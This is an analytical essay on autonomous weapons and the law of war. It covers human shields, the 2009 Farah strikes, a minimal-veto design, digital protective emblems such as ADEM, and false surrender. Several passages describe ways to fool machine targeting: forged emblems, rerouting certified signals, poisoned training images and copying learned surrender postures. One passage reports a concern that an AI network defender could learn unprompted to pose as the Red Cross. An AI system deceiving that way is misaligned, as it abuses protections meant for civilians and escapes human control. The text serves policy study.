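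The law already deals with abuse of protected status. A hospital can lose its special protection if fighters use it to harm the enemy, but the attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, time to stop. The warning also gives staff a chance to deny a false accusation. The ICRC complains that states now dismiss the protection of hospitals too easily by alleging misuse. Henckaerts, who runs the ICRC project that updates the official commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, writes in *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025) that exceptions in those treaties "were never meant to swallow the rule".

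The ICRC also warns that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will kill civilians faster and on a larger scale. A software update that gives the red cross emblem less weight endangers every hospital the fleet flies over, rather than the single hospital endangered when a pilot wrongly dismisses the emblem.

The ICRC has not always been so strict about human shields. In one of its training manuals, it told commanders to do their best to protect shields but allowed them to consider the defender's conduct when judging proportionality, which is close to Dinstein's position. The political scientist Neve Gordon and the anthropologist Nicola Perugini quote the manual in Just Security's *Human Shields*.

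### Whether loosening would save lives

Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths needs to know whether loosening the veto would reduce it. Suppose there are 100 military sites with five human shields at each, and a strike on a site kills all five. Under a strict veto, the attacker strikes each site with probability 0.1. The expected number of deaths is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ per site, or 50 in all.

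Suppose the attacker loosens the veto and strikes shielded sites with probability 0.6. If a share $s$ of the sites still have shields, the expected number of deaths per site is $0.6 \times 5 \times s = 3s$, which is lower than 0.5 only if $s$ is below one-sixth.

| Sites that still have shields after loosening | Expected deaths of shields per 100 sites |
|---|---|
| All | 300 |
| Half | 150 |
| One in four | 75 |
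| One in six | 50 (same as under the strict veto) |
| One in ten | 30 |

Loosening the veto would save lives only if more than five in six opponents gave up shielding. The share still shielding would have to be lower than the old strike probability divided by the new one, whether each site has five shields or fifty. That limit falls if opponents respond by adding shields, as Artz expects them to at first. With ten shields at each site instead of five, loosening would save lives only if fewer than one site in twelve still had them.

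Loosening the veto also does worse if opponents are slow to stop using shields. If the attacker strikes at 100 sites a month and every opponent keeps using shields for the first month, loosening causes 250 extra deaths that month. Each later month with no shields at all would save 50 lives, so it would take five such months to offset the first.

Dunlap's reply is that this sum leaves out the people whom a spared target goes on to kill. He asks who is morally accountable for them. To include them, suppose each site that survives later kills $k$ people elsewhere, and that the attacker strikes unshielded sites with probability 0.8. Under the strict veto, the expected toll is $0.5 + 0.9k$ a site. After loosening, it is $3s + k(0.4s + 0.2(1-s))$. Loosening reduces total deaths if

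$$s < \frac{0.5 + 0.7k}{3 + 0.2k}.$$

| People each surviving site goes on to kill | Loosening reduces total deaths if the share of sites with shields is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 100% |

If each surviving site would kill more than five people, loosening the veto saves lives even when no opponent stops using human shields, because each strike prevents more deaths than it causes.

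Haque accepts that attackers should weigh those deaths, but points out that the proportionality rule already lets them. A veto that counts five shields in full can still permit an attack on a launcher that is about to hit a crowded town. It would forbid the same attack on a store of old rifles, whereas a rule that gave all shields less weight could permit both. Dunlap's reply is therefore a good objection to a veto that blocks every attack near civilians, but a weak objection if the veto weighs the harm on both sides.

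Dunlap's evidence that restraint leads to more deaths comes from Afghanistan. After General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes in mid-2009, civilian casualties rose 31% in a year, and Dunlap attributes the whole rise to insurgents. Under more permissive rules from mid-2010, the increase slowed to 15% by the end of that year and 8% the year after. But about 30,000 extra American troops also arrived in 2010, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the rules. Dunlap also doesn't show that fighters spared by the restrictions did the killing.

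### Why opponents might keep using shields

In the first table, whether to loosen the veto depends on how many opponents would give up shielding. Dunlap expects that many would. Opponents who use human shields have to guard, feed and house their captives, who also make a group easier to spot from the air. Few would go to that trouble if the shields didn't work.

Haque replies that most people fighters use as shields are not hostages. A fighter who steps into an apartment block, or a unit that fires rockets from a schoolyard, does not have to feed the civilians there. This kind of shielding requires almost nothing from fighters, so even a small or doubtful benefit makes it worthwhile.

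One such benefit is the outrage that follows when civilians die. Dunlap at first doubted that it mattered much, since precise weapons had made such deaths rarer and the American public still supported drone strikes. In his later post he accepts that opponents expect shields either to protect them or to bring a "propaganda windfall". The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* describes a dilemma in which an attacker who strikes may lose legitimacy and one who refrains loses a military advantage. In the earlier example, an opponent who valued the outrage at 3 units went on using shields even with no veto. If every opponent were like that, loosening the veto would raise the toll in the first table from 50 to 300 and keep it there.

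Dorf on Law's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014) also argues that even if the law allowed unlimited killing of shields, many countries would hold back for moral reasons or because they feared bad publicity, so shields would keep some of their value. This may apply less to autonomous weapons, because a machine without a veto won't stop an attack at the last moment, although the government that sends it might still hold back.

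Haque and Van Schaack would deter shielding by punishing the people who do it, which is the weakest part of their case. A contributor to ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) observes that states are often "very good at writing laws and very poor at enforcing them". Dunlap complains that critics of the manual leave armies facing systematic shielding with no option but to accept setbacks and even defeats. If the veto is kept, armies would have to accept roughly that until courts punish shielding reliably.

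### When attackers allege shielding

Loosening the veto for shields gives attackers a reason to say that the people they killed were shields. Gordon and Perugini (2021), in *Proximate human shields*, searched major English-language newspapers from November 2015 through October 2016 and counted the people whom reporters described as human shields. Of these, seven had volunteered, 9,456 had been forced, and the other 3,354,800 simply lived near the fighting.

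The method inflates that last number by taking the largest figure that any article gave for an incident, and a few estimates for whole cities could account for most of the number. The count of articles is less lopsided, but it also shows the term used more often for people who lived amid the fighting (731 of 1,221 articles) than for people whom fighters had coerced (272).

If a machine gave human shields less weight than other civilians, someone would have to specify who counted as a shield. An officer could then lower the protection of everyone in a district by marking the whole district as shielded, even if no fighter had moved or detained any resident.

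Dunlap sees no evidence that strong states use the "human shield" label to excuse civilian deaths, and thinks Gordon and Perugini may be generalising from Gaza. He points out that US policy at the time required "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians. Van Schaack, however, describes Sri Lanka's government using the label this way in the last weeks of the civil war in 2009, when as many as 40,000 civilians may have died. The Tamil Tigers did use civilians as human buffers, but a United Nations panel also condemned the government for deliberately shelling hospitals, food queues and its own no-fire zones.

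Unverified legal opinions, apparently written for the government, later appeared on Sri Lankan websites. According to these opinions, the Tigers' conduct entitled the army to more latitude on civilian deaths. According to one, even if 40,000 people had died, the offensive had saved more than 295,000. This reasoning applies Dunlap's argument about spared targets to an entire war, and at that scale it can justify almost anything. Van Schaack objects that the law counts only the concrete advantage of a particular attack.

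### The Farah air strikes, May 2009

On 4 May 2009, Afghan and US forces fought the Taliban for hours around Gerani, a village in Farah province in western Afghanistan, and US aircraft bombed the village. Stars and Stripes' *Errors made in Afghanistan airstrikes* (2009) gives the Afghan government's estimate of 140 civilian deaths. The country's human rights commission counted as many as 86. US investigators counted about 26 but accepted that the true number could be higher.

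American commanders disputed the villagers' account from the start. *US Commander* (Pessin, 2009) reports that General David McKiernan, who led US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, said on 6 May that he had a "distinctly different" version of events. Four days later General David Petraeus, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said on television that the Taliban appeared to have forced civilians to stay in the houses they were firing from. A joint US-Afghan statement accused the Taliban of using civilians as "human shields" (quoted in CENTCOM, *Commander*, 2009).

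The accusation had some support. Doctors at the hospital in Farah said patients had told them several times that the Taliban fought from rooftops and made people stay in their compounds. But other residents said the militants had left hours before the bombing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Petraeus affirms Taliban targeted, killed in air raids* (2009).

A US brigadier general from outside Afghanistan then led an investigation, and CENTCOM published a summary in June as *U.S. Central Command Investigation into Civilian Casualties in Farah Province, Afghanistan* (2009). Investigators found that four daylight strikes by F/A-18F jets had hit the Taliban's front line, followed all guidance and killed no civilians. After sunset, a B-1B bomber made three more strikes, none of which followed all the guidance. The first destroyed a mosque that the Taliban were using as a command post, probably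 without killing civilians.

Before each of the other two strikes, the crew watched a group of adults move quickly through the dark in an evenly spaced formation and enter a building. Neither the crew nor the commander on the ground could tell whether civilians were already inside. The commander ordered the bombing anyway, although the last group was moving away from his troops. The investigators judged the strikes lawful but concluded that the failure to apply all the guidance "likely resulted in civilian casualties". Los Angeles Times' *Afghan procedure faulted* quotes a CENTCOM spokeswoman as saying, "We made mistakes that led to civilian deaths."

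The investigators blamed the Taliban for fighting from inhabited areas, but in their summary they did not repeat Petraeus's claim that fighters had kept civilians in the houses. They also recorded that Afghan troops had met about 300 villagers on the road who said the Taliban had driven them out. Fighters may still have held other people back, but the strikes on the Taliban's firing line killed no civilians, and the civilians who died were probably in buildings that the crew had only seen people enter. Even real shielding would not explain why US forces bombed those buildings without knowing who was inside.

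The journalist Gareth Porter goes further in Global Issues' *US-AFGHANISTAN*, arguing that the summary confirms that the last two strikes killed no insurgents. He infers this from the investigators' silence about Taliban deaths there, which is weak evidence, especially as the full report is classified. He also notes that a US spokeswoman was still saying on 3 June that the Taliban had forced civilians to remain. By the next day, Stars and Stripes had reported that an unnamed military official admitted some of the strikes had broken the rules of engagement.

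A veto that required someone to confirm that a building was free of civilians would have blocked both strikes, whatever the Taliban had done. It would also have denied the commander two attacks he thought were needed. His troops were still taking some fire, and he believed the groups were gathering to attack again.

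## The case for a narrower veto that is harder to fool

The bomber crew over Gerani could not tell whether the buildings below held civilians, and a machine might have done no better. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a veto that would not have to make that judgement, which they call MinAI ("minimally-just autonomy using artificial intelligence"). People would choose the target and order the attack. The weapon's software could only call the attack off, and would do so if it detected a protected symbol, a protected site, or a person who was surrendering or already out of the fight. Other engineers and lawyers are working on electronic emblems that a machine could verify, which might make such a veto harder to fool.

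### The minimal veto

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with Arkin's ethical governor, which they call the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine. The governor has to work out everything that is permissible, including how much civilian harm a target justifies. They think this reasoning is likely to run into difficulty and gives the machine more ways to make a fatal error. MinAI has a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit. It doesn't use a table to weigh civilian harm against military necessity, or check whether it is obliged to fire.

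Part of the case for a narrower veto rested on earlier AI failures, such as Microsoft's offensive chatbot Tay, and is now dated. The argument against complexity holds up better, because each extra judgement a machine makes gives an opponent another input to manipulate. In Arkin's convoy simulation, replacing the taxi with a full bus might have blocked the attack. The bus would make no difference to a MinAI weapon, because it does not count bystanders.

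With a narrower veto, nothing on the weapon will spare the people in the bus if they arrive after the commander approves the attack. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, and suggest that AI might prevent such accidents. But a train carries no protective emblem and is not obviously on their list of triggers. Adding "civilians nearby" to the list would save the passengers, but it would also let human shields work again.

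The Farah strikes show how much a short list can miss. Galliott and Scholz would let programmers load the locations of religious sites, schools and hospitals into a weapon. If the village mosque had been on such a list, MinAI could have stopped the strike on it, which probably killed no civilians. But it would have allowed the two later strikes on unmarked buildings, where civilians probably died.

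### How Galliott and Scholz answer the exploitation problem

The narrower veto's main defence against forged emblems is that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the targeting team did not expect. Suppose analysts watch fighters load shells into a lorry with a red cross on its roof. The analysts conclude that the cross is false and approve an attack, and the weapon ignores the cross because they expected it. If the analysts had seen a plain lorry and the weapon found a red cross on arrival, it would abort.

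This defeats a forgery that analysts see in advance, but not one that appears later. A driver could keep a sheet with a red cross in the cab and spread it over the roof at the sound of a drone. Analysts who review the aborted attack can treat the cross as expected next time, if they can find the lorry again. The trick would only delay an attack on a fixed ammunition store, but it might let a mobile launcher escape for good.

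The rule also relies heavily on the earlier human assessment. Suppose analysts examine 100 sites with red crosses, of which 90 are real medical sites and 10 hide weapons, and they misjudge 5% of each kind. On average, they will clear 9.5 of the false sites and 4.5 of the real ones for attack, so about a third of the sites they clear will be real hospitals or clinics. The weapon will not correct these mistakes, because the analysts have already listed the crosses as expected.

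MinAI would be more useful when the people ordering an attack have overlooked the emblem or do not know what the building is. On 3 October 2015, US air strikes destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler et al., 2024) cites the attack as a sign that sending a hospital's GPS coordinates to the warring parties does not reliably protect it. A weapon that carried those coordinates could have refused an order from someone who had mistaken the hospital for something else, but it would have obeyed someone who knew about the hospital and had marked it as expected.

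Galliott and Scholz also suggest checking suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. They argue that a forgery could help the attacker, because a red cross is easy to spot from the air and one that matches no known medical site stands out. Such a check could work for a large building over several days, but it is much harder for an ambulance that a drone will reach in 20 seconds. The Red Cross may also have no complete list to consult, since no international body approves each use of the emblem. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) explains that the competent authority for each authorised user decides when and where to display it. A cross that the Red Cross cannot confirm could therefore still belong to a real clinic.

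The weapon would keep a log for later review. If logs show five aborted attacks on the same unit in a month, each because of a red cross, investigators would have reason to examine that unit. The first few forgeries would still succeed, and a log may not reach anyone if the weapon has a poor radio link and destroys itself after aborting. Hinck and colleagues warn that a drone's operators may never learn that it avoided a target because of an emblem, or may be unable to establish whether the emblem was justified. A log of vetoes would also omit the more dangerous mistake, in which analysts dismiss a real emblem and the veto is never triggered. To find those cases, investigators would need a record of every emblem the analysts told the weapon to expect, with the reasons.

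Galliott and Scholz would publish the code and the training images so that researchers everywhere could find weaknesses and poorer countries could use the system cheaply. States could share some of this through the legal reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires. Opponents could also download the code and rehearse against an exact copy, but they can already learn a good deal by probing a secret system, and secrecy keeps out researchers who would report what they found. Openness helps if armies can update their weapons faster than opponents can use a new trick. Someone could also slip corrupted examples into an open collection of images and create a hidden gap in the protection, a risk that Hinck and colleagues raise about training data in general. Galliott and Scholz are fairly optimistic that object detectors resist painted patterns outside the laboratory, but that claim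 depends on later experiments.

They also consider an enemy who jams or shoots at the weapon's sensors. They reason that someone who does this in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the veto isn't needed. That is reasonable for a launcher standing alone, but if it is next to a clinic, gunfire from its crew is no evidence about the patients. A jammer can also blind weapons flying over other people.

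### Emblems on several frequencies

A better veto is of little use if the weapon can't detect the emblem. Hinck and colleagues, writing with funding from the German defence ministry, point out that the SMArt 155 artillery shell searches for targets with infrared and millimetre-wave sensors. It attacks without human confirmation if an object meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. Painting a cross on a vehicle doesn't change any of these. Armies also use the same model of armoured vehicle for combat units and medics, so a small emblem on the side may be the only visible difference.

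They propose an emblem that works across several frequencies. For a fixed hospital, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The hospital's radar beacon continuously transmits its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and uses GPS to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is authentic.
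4. It sends a short-range radio request to an identification tag at the hospital.
5. If the tag answers, the weapon abandons the attack and leaves the area.

A forger would have to defeat the beacon, the database and the tag, which is much harder than painting a roof. The signals could also give the hospital up to 30 seconds' warning of an incoming missile. But if the weapon can't reach the database, the check fails, and Hinck and colleagues suggest letting a person decide. They admit that a cheat could use even a brief pause to shoot the weapon down.

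They would authenticate the code with digital certificates like those that let a browser confirm a website's identity. A trusted organisation signs each certificate, and a machine checks the signature. They considered a blockchain, a shared database with no central owner, but preferred a neutral central authority and suggested the ICRC. That authority could revoke one misused emblem, or every emblem belonging to an offending side. Revoking every emblem would strip real hospitals of their electronic protection because of someone else's misuse, much like switching off the hospital rule because some crosses are forged.

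There are practical obstacles too. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a passive radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate. Every army would also have to put compatible sensors on its new weapons and refit or retire the old ones.

Hinck and colleagues have a weaker plan for protecting people on the move. An ambulance has no fixed position to register, and a medic can't carry a radar beacon. They suggest putting radio tags on all handheld weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. A fighter could defeat this by removing the tag, so they would add software that recognises wounded or surrendering people from their posture. They concede that an opponent could work out which postures the software has learned and train fighters to copy them.

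### The Authentic Digital Emblem

The Red Cross's own project is further along, though it was designed for cyberattacks. The Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) marks servers and other network services so that military hackers can recognise and spare them. It does not mark buildings or people, and a drone filming a hospital roof would not detect it. It is still the most developed example of a protective sign that machines can authenticate. The ICRC settled on it after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

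*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes how a digital emblem works. The organisation that runs a protected server issues the emblem as a short statement listing the server's address and the emblem's start and expiry dates. It signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An authority, such as a state, signs a separate endorsement confirming that the key belongs to the organisation and that the organisation may issue emblems.

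A machine that finds an emblem first checks every signature and confirms that the endorsements form an unbroken chain to the key that signed the emblem. It rejects the emblem if an endorsement in that chain has expired or if the emblem exceeds an endorsement's limits, for example by covering an unauthorised address. It then checks that the organisation has committed to its main key through a web certificate in a public log, so the organisation cannot later deny that the key was its own. Finally, it looks for endorsements from outside authorities and compares their keys with one it already trusts.

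The result is a grade, lowest for an unsigned emblem and highest for one endorsed by a trusted outside authority. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem signed only with an unknown key.

The specification lets each user decide which authorities to trust, and suggests that soldiers could use the keys of their own state or its allies. But the hospitals an army is most likely to hit are on the enemy's side, and the enemy's government may have endorsed them. An army that trusts only its own state and allies would give those hospitals a lower grade. Non-governmental organisations can also act as authorities, so endorsements from a neutral body might solve this.

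Revocation works mainly through the web certificate that ties an organisation to its key. If the issuer revokes that certificate, the organisation's emblems no longer pass the full check. Emblems and endorsements also expire, and an authority can set a maximum lifetime. The sample emblem in the specification lasts about 31 days. If fighters stole the signing key on the first day, they might misuse that emblem for a month unless the issuer revoked the certificate and the machines checking emblems received notice. A one-day emblem would shorten that period, but a besieged hospital that lost its internet connection for a week would also lose its emblem.

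ADEM differs from the proposal by Hinck and colleagues on two points that matter for weapons. The ICRC insists on decentralised control, so no single body would approve or distribute every emblem. It also wants attackers to be able to check an emblem without revealing themselves. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, explain that defenders could otherwise use the emblem as an alarm, so attackers would avoid checking it. The radio exchange with a hospital's tag has this drawback, because a weapon reveals its approach when it sends a request.

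Forging a certificate is very hard, but an opponent may be able to misuse a genuine one. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest network administrator could give a military computer the address of a protected server, or route its traffic through one. The attacker would then see a genuine emblem and wrongly conclude that it covers the military computer. On a battlefield, an opponent could similarly move a hospital's certified beacon to an ammunition store. Comparing the beacon's position with its registered one would expose the move for a building, but not for an ambulance, which has no fixed position.

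Liskij and colleagues built a stronger version that uses secure hardware inside the protected device to show that the emblem and the device belong together. This adds about 144 milliseconds to each secure connection. The attacker must also break into the device before checking the emblem, and that step has no obvious counterpart for a drone.

### Tests and standards

ADEM has been tested, but published accounts give little detail about how it performed. *The digital emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace*, by Linker, dates ADEM's first test with NATO to a military exercise in 2025. Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, mentions a trial at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, and slides from CIOR (2025), an association of reserve officers, list ADEM among the innovations in the centre's exercises.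 Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have also tested the prototype. None of these accounts reports how often attackers found the emblem, how often they respected it or whether anyone abused it, and none describes a test on a weapon that fires at physical targets.

Kwik and Wiese worry that an AI system defending a military network could learn by trial and error that posing as the Red Cross reduces attacks, and start doing so without a human order. They think such a system would be extremely unlikely to fake a certificate-based emblem. That seems right for the signature itself, but the routing trick that Liskij and colleagues describe does not involve faking a signature.

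The ICRC presented its prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026 and began a second phase of development, which Swissinfo expects to take several years. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, which supports the project, says that real-world testing is still needed on how to deploy the emblem and how others can find, authenticate and verify it.

Technical standards are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. The launch had slipped in 2024 because participants disagreed about how many kinds of organisation should benefit, according to Ermert's *DIEM*. The group's charter requires it to agree on requirements, then an overall design, then a technical protocol. The group had planned to hold a final round of comments on the requirements in November 2025. In July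 2026 the requirements were still a draft and were the only document the group had adopted, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, while ADEM's specification was an individual proposal.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, expects to finish a technical report in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would also have to write the emblem into the law of war by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol. As of late 2026, ADEM is a working prototype without an agreed standard, and the version for physical targets is only a proposal.

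### Objections to electronic protection

A beacon that helps a careful army avoid a hospital also reveals its location to an army that wants to destroy it. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC responded to this concern by telling Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but "the opposite proved true". However, a painted cross is hard to see from 100 kilometres away, and nobody can program a missile to home in on it from that distance.

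Whether a beacon makes a field clinic safer depends on how many drone operators want to destroy it. In an invented example, 1,000 armed drones pass a clinic. Without a beacon, 1% of the drones whose operators would spare the clinic hit it by mistake, and 20% of the drones whose operators want to destroy it find and hit it. A beacon cuts the rate of mistakes to 0.1% but raises the success rate of deliberate attacks to 80%.

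| Share of drones sent to destroy the clinic | Expected strikes without a beacon | Expected strikes with a beacon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 12 | 9 |
| 2% | 14 | 17 |
| 5% | 20 | 41 |

With these figures, the beacon does more harm than good once about 1.5% of the drones are hostile to the clinic. A large city hospital is different because it is already on every map. If hostile drones could hit it 70% of the time without a beacon, the break-even share would rise to about 8%. This difference supports Hinck and colleagues' advice to keep long-range transmitters off mobile units. Fainchtein and colleagues want emblems to be removable, so that those responsible for a site can decide whether the risk is worth it.

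If a hospital may switch its signal off, a missing signal can't mean that the building is a lawful target. The signal may also be missing because of jamming, a power cut, an expired certificate or a lack of money to install the system. Liskij and colleagues likewise say that a failed check in their own design does not show that a device lacks protection. The emblem only shows a protection that the law already gives. A designer should therefore treat a valid certificate as an additional reason for a weapon to hold fire, and never treat the lack of one as a reason to shoot.

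But this rule gives up much of the benefit against forgery, because an opponent can keep painting crosses if a cross without a certificate still stops the weapon. Suppose a district has 100 vehicles with red crosses, of which 80 are real ambulances and 20 are fakes, and 60 of the real ones have working certificates. A weapon that ignored the 40 uncertified crosses would expose 20 real ambulances to attack to reach 20 fakes. A safer design would hold fire on all 100 vehicles and ask people to examine the 40 without certificates. The certificates would still cut the checking by more than half.

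Most civilians would have no certificate. The emblem projects focus on medical services and certain humanitarian organisations, and coverage would be patchy even among these. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most humanitarian medical groups mark their hospitals with their own logos, which customary law also protects if attackers can reasonably understand them. Standards bodies could later add schools or water systems, but a family in a car will not have a signing key. A weapon still has to recognise such people by their appearance and behaviour, which give opponents the most opportunities for disguise.

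Authentication also cannot reveal that fighters have moved into a genuine hospital. ADEM's rules require organisations to mark only services with exclusively protected uses, but the software checks signatures, not what people do with the server. A certified ambulance carrying rifles would likewise pass the check. Someone could revoke its certificate after an investigation, but under a decentralised system that may fall to the government whose fighters are misusing the ambulance. Gisel answers that once the emblem is part of the law, states will have to suppress abuse, as they already must with painted emblems, but this depends on the same enforcement that has often failed.

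Neither the narrower veto nor the certificates solves the problem of human shields. Captives around a launcher have no emblem to authenticate, and MinAI protects them only if they trigger one of its few rules. Better authentication could even make real hospitals more attractive to fighters, because if weapons reliably spare certified buildings and certificates are hard to forge, the easiest way to get that protection is to occupy a real hospital.

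## The case for leaving disguise and surrender to human judgement

A certificate can identify a hospital, but a soldier who wants to surrender can usually only raise their hands, and so can one feigning surrender. From the air, a fighter in a farmer's clothes may also look the same as a farmer. Some critics of autonomous weapons would leave these judgements to people. They argue that better sensors won't solve the problem, because the difference lies in what the person intends to do next.

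The philosopher Robert Sparrow works out the argument about surrender in detail in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He accepts that machines can tell a tank from a civilian lorry, but asks whether they could also tell that the tank's crew had surrendered. He discusses the ethics of the question and leaves the legal analysis to lawyers.

### What a surrender consists of

Surrender saves lives on both sides, because troops who can give up safely have less reason to fight to the end. Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors.

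Sparrow finds three intentions in a surrender. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends the signal to be so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent. Sparrow includes the third intention because a sincere surrender turns the soldier from a lawful target into a protected person as soon as the soldier signals it, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

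The signal for surrender depends on the setting. Tank crews turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out onto the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew go on deck. Sparrow thinks aircraft in combat have no widely agreed signal. But in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who defends autonomous weapons, cites an ICRC commentary that describes one. The crew waggle the wings and, if they can, open the cockpit. Since Sparrow and Heller disagree about this, a programmer can't simply copy a standard list of signals.

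Part of Sparrow's case is out of date. In 2015 he thought that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine, and that recognising surrender might stay difficult for decades. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, reports that machines can reliably recognise people laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and that some existing weapons already do. This progress does not affect Sparrow's argument about false surrender, which applies even to a machine that recognises every raised hand.

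### False surrender

If a weapon spares everyone who surrenders, troops can put their hands up when it arrives and pick up their rifles when it leaves. Sparrow warns that such a weapon would be extremely easy to fool. It might never stop a unit that knew the trick. Better recognition of surrender makes the problem worse, as the compliance paradox predicts.

Sparrow argues that before ignoring a surrender from a unit that appears to have faked one already, a machine would need to establish with high confidence that the first surrender really was false and that the unit has the same motive this time. The soldiers may have run out of ammunition since then, or watched half their friends die. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software calculates an 80% chance that the first surrender was false, and that a unit that has cheated once has a 70% chance of cheating again. If honest units never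 cheat, the chance that the second surrender is false is only $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so a machine that fired would have a 44% chance of killing people who were sincerely surrendering.

Sparrow adds in a footnote that a drone probably can't take prisoners, so soldiers who surrender to one when no enemy troops are nearby may find themselves alone again. He thinks they would be within their rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. On video, though, an honest surrender of this kind looks just like a false one, because both show soldiers surrendering and later fighting. Commanders who saw enough of these videos might come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

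The military ethicist Stephen Coleman suggests that soldiers can surrender only to a unit able to take control of them. If so, nobody could surrender to a drone, and a drone would not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow rejects this argument because an army that sent such machines to hunt alone over a wide area would give its enemies no chance to save their lives by surrendering, which comes close to ordering that there be no survivors.

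### How reliable a machine would have to be

Sparrow describes three standards a machine might have to meet: doing as well as soldiers actually do in war, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Suppose soldiers in a war actually shoot 10 of every 100 people who surrender to them, and soldiers who made every reasonable effort would shoot 3. A machine that shot 7 would meet only the lowest standard.

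Anyone who cares mainly about the number of deaths should accept a machine that saves three people in every hundred. Someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right to protection can answer that an army owes its enemies no less care when it sends a robot than when it sends soldiers. Sparrow considers requiring near-perfection harder to defend but still arguable, since nothing obvious limits how good a machine could become. He does not choose between the three positions.

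Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, would let the standard vary with what the attacker can see. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a pilot is not legally expected to notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in the man's trench would see. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully use a drone whose poor camera missed some wounded men. As a safeguard, Wood says commanders must not send a limited machine on missions where its mistakes would be too serious. But he allows exceptions for critical missions, and commanders in a hard war may find that most of their missions are critical.

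### Keeping the decision with a person

One solution is to require a human to approve each attack before the machine fires. Sparrow points out that every attack would need approval, because a machine that sought it only when it detected a possible surrender would still fire on people whose surrender it had missed. This would also require a working radio link and a person with time to think, and armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can operate without either.

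Programmers could instead let the machine attack only troops who are firing, since those troops have clearly not surrendered. Sparrow expects the enemy to respond by lawfully holding fire whenever the machine is near. A weapon that stops troops in a trench from firing by circling above them would be useful, but it could not attack troops who are moving but not firing.

Soldiers could also carry radio beacons to signal surrender, but militias probably would not have them, and a regular soldier might lose his. Weapons would still have to recognise other signs of surrender unless armies agreed that only a beacon counted. Under that rule, a man with his hands up and a broken beacon would have no way to surrender.

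Sparrow would prefer to use these weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to see, such as against submarines underwater. Elsewhere, he thinks the person who launches the weapon can be responsible for checking for surrender, provided the weapon is on a "tight leash", with a short flight and a few targets already in view. A torpedo can run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo still sinks it, Sparrow considers this a tragedy but not a war crime.

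On a "long leash", a machine might search a wide area for weeks and attack people whom no one had looked at. Sparrow says he is torn about this. If the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough, a commander could perhaps accept responsibility for it in advance. But he suspects that attackers owe it to each person they are about to kill to check whether that person has surrendered, however low the average risk.

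The longer a weapon operates on its own, the easier it also is for an opponent to cheat. Troops have almost no time to fake a surrender if a missile arrives in twenty seconds, but they have plenty if a drone circles for an hour.

### Fighters in civilian clothes

Additional Protocol I requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. When irregular fighters cannot do so, they must at least carry their weapons openly during the fighting and while the enemy can see them beforehand. A soldier may therefore wear jeans on leave, but commits perfidy by wearing them to get close to a checkpoint and shoot the guards.

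An enemy soldier in civilian clothes is still a soldier, and an attacker that knows this may attack him. Usually the attacker does not know, and the presumption of civilian status then protects him until he takes a direct part in the fighting. According to the ICRC guidance that Heller cites, direct participation includes shooting at the enemy, marking targets and delivering ammunition to the front line.

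Wood concludes that where fighters wear no uniforms, attackers, whether soldiers or machines, often have to hold their fire until someone does something hostile. He thinks a machine could detect many hostile acts by recognising objects and movements, such as a rifle pointing at friendly troops. But a man directing mortar fire by phone looks much like a man phoning his wife, and in a civil war ordinary people may carry rifles to protect themselves. Wood suggests that a cautious program would treat all of them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence that they were not.

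A disguised fighter can use that caution to get the first shot. If the shot hits a cheap drone, the attacker identifies the fighter and loses far less than if it had hit a soldier. A fighter who doesn't shoot at the drone can also walk past it unharmed to reach people they can kill.

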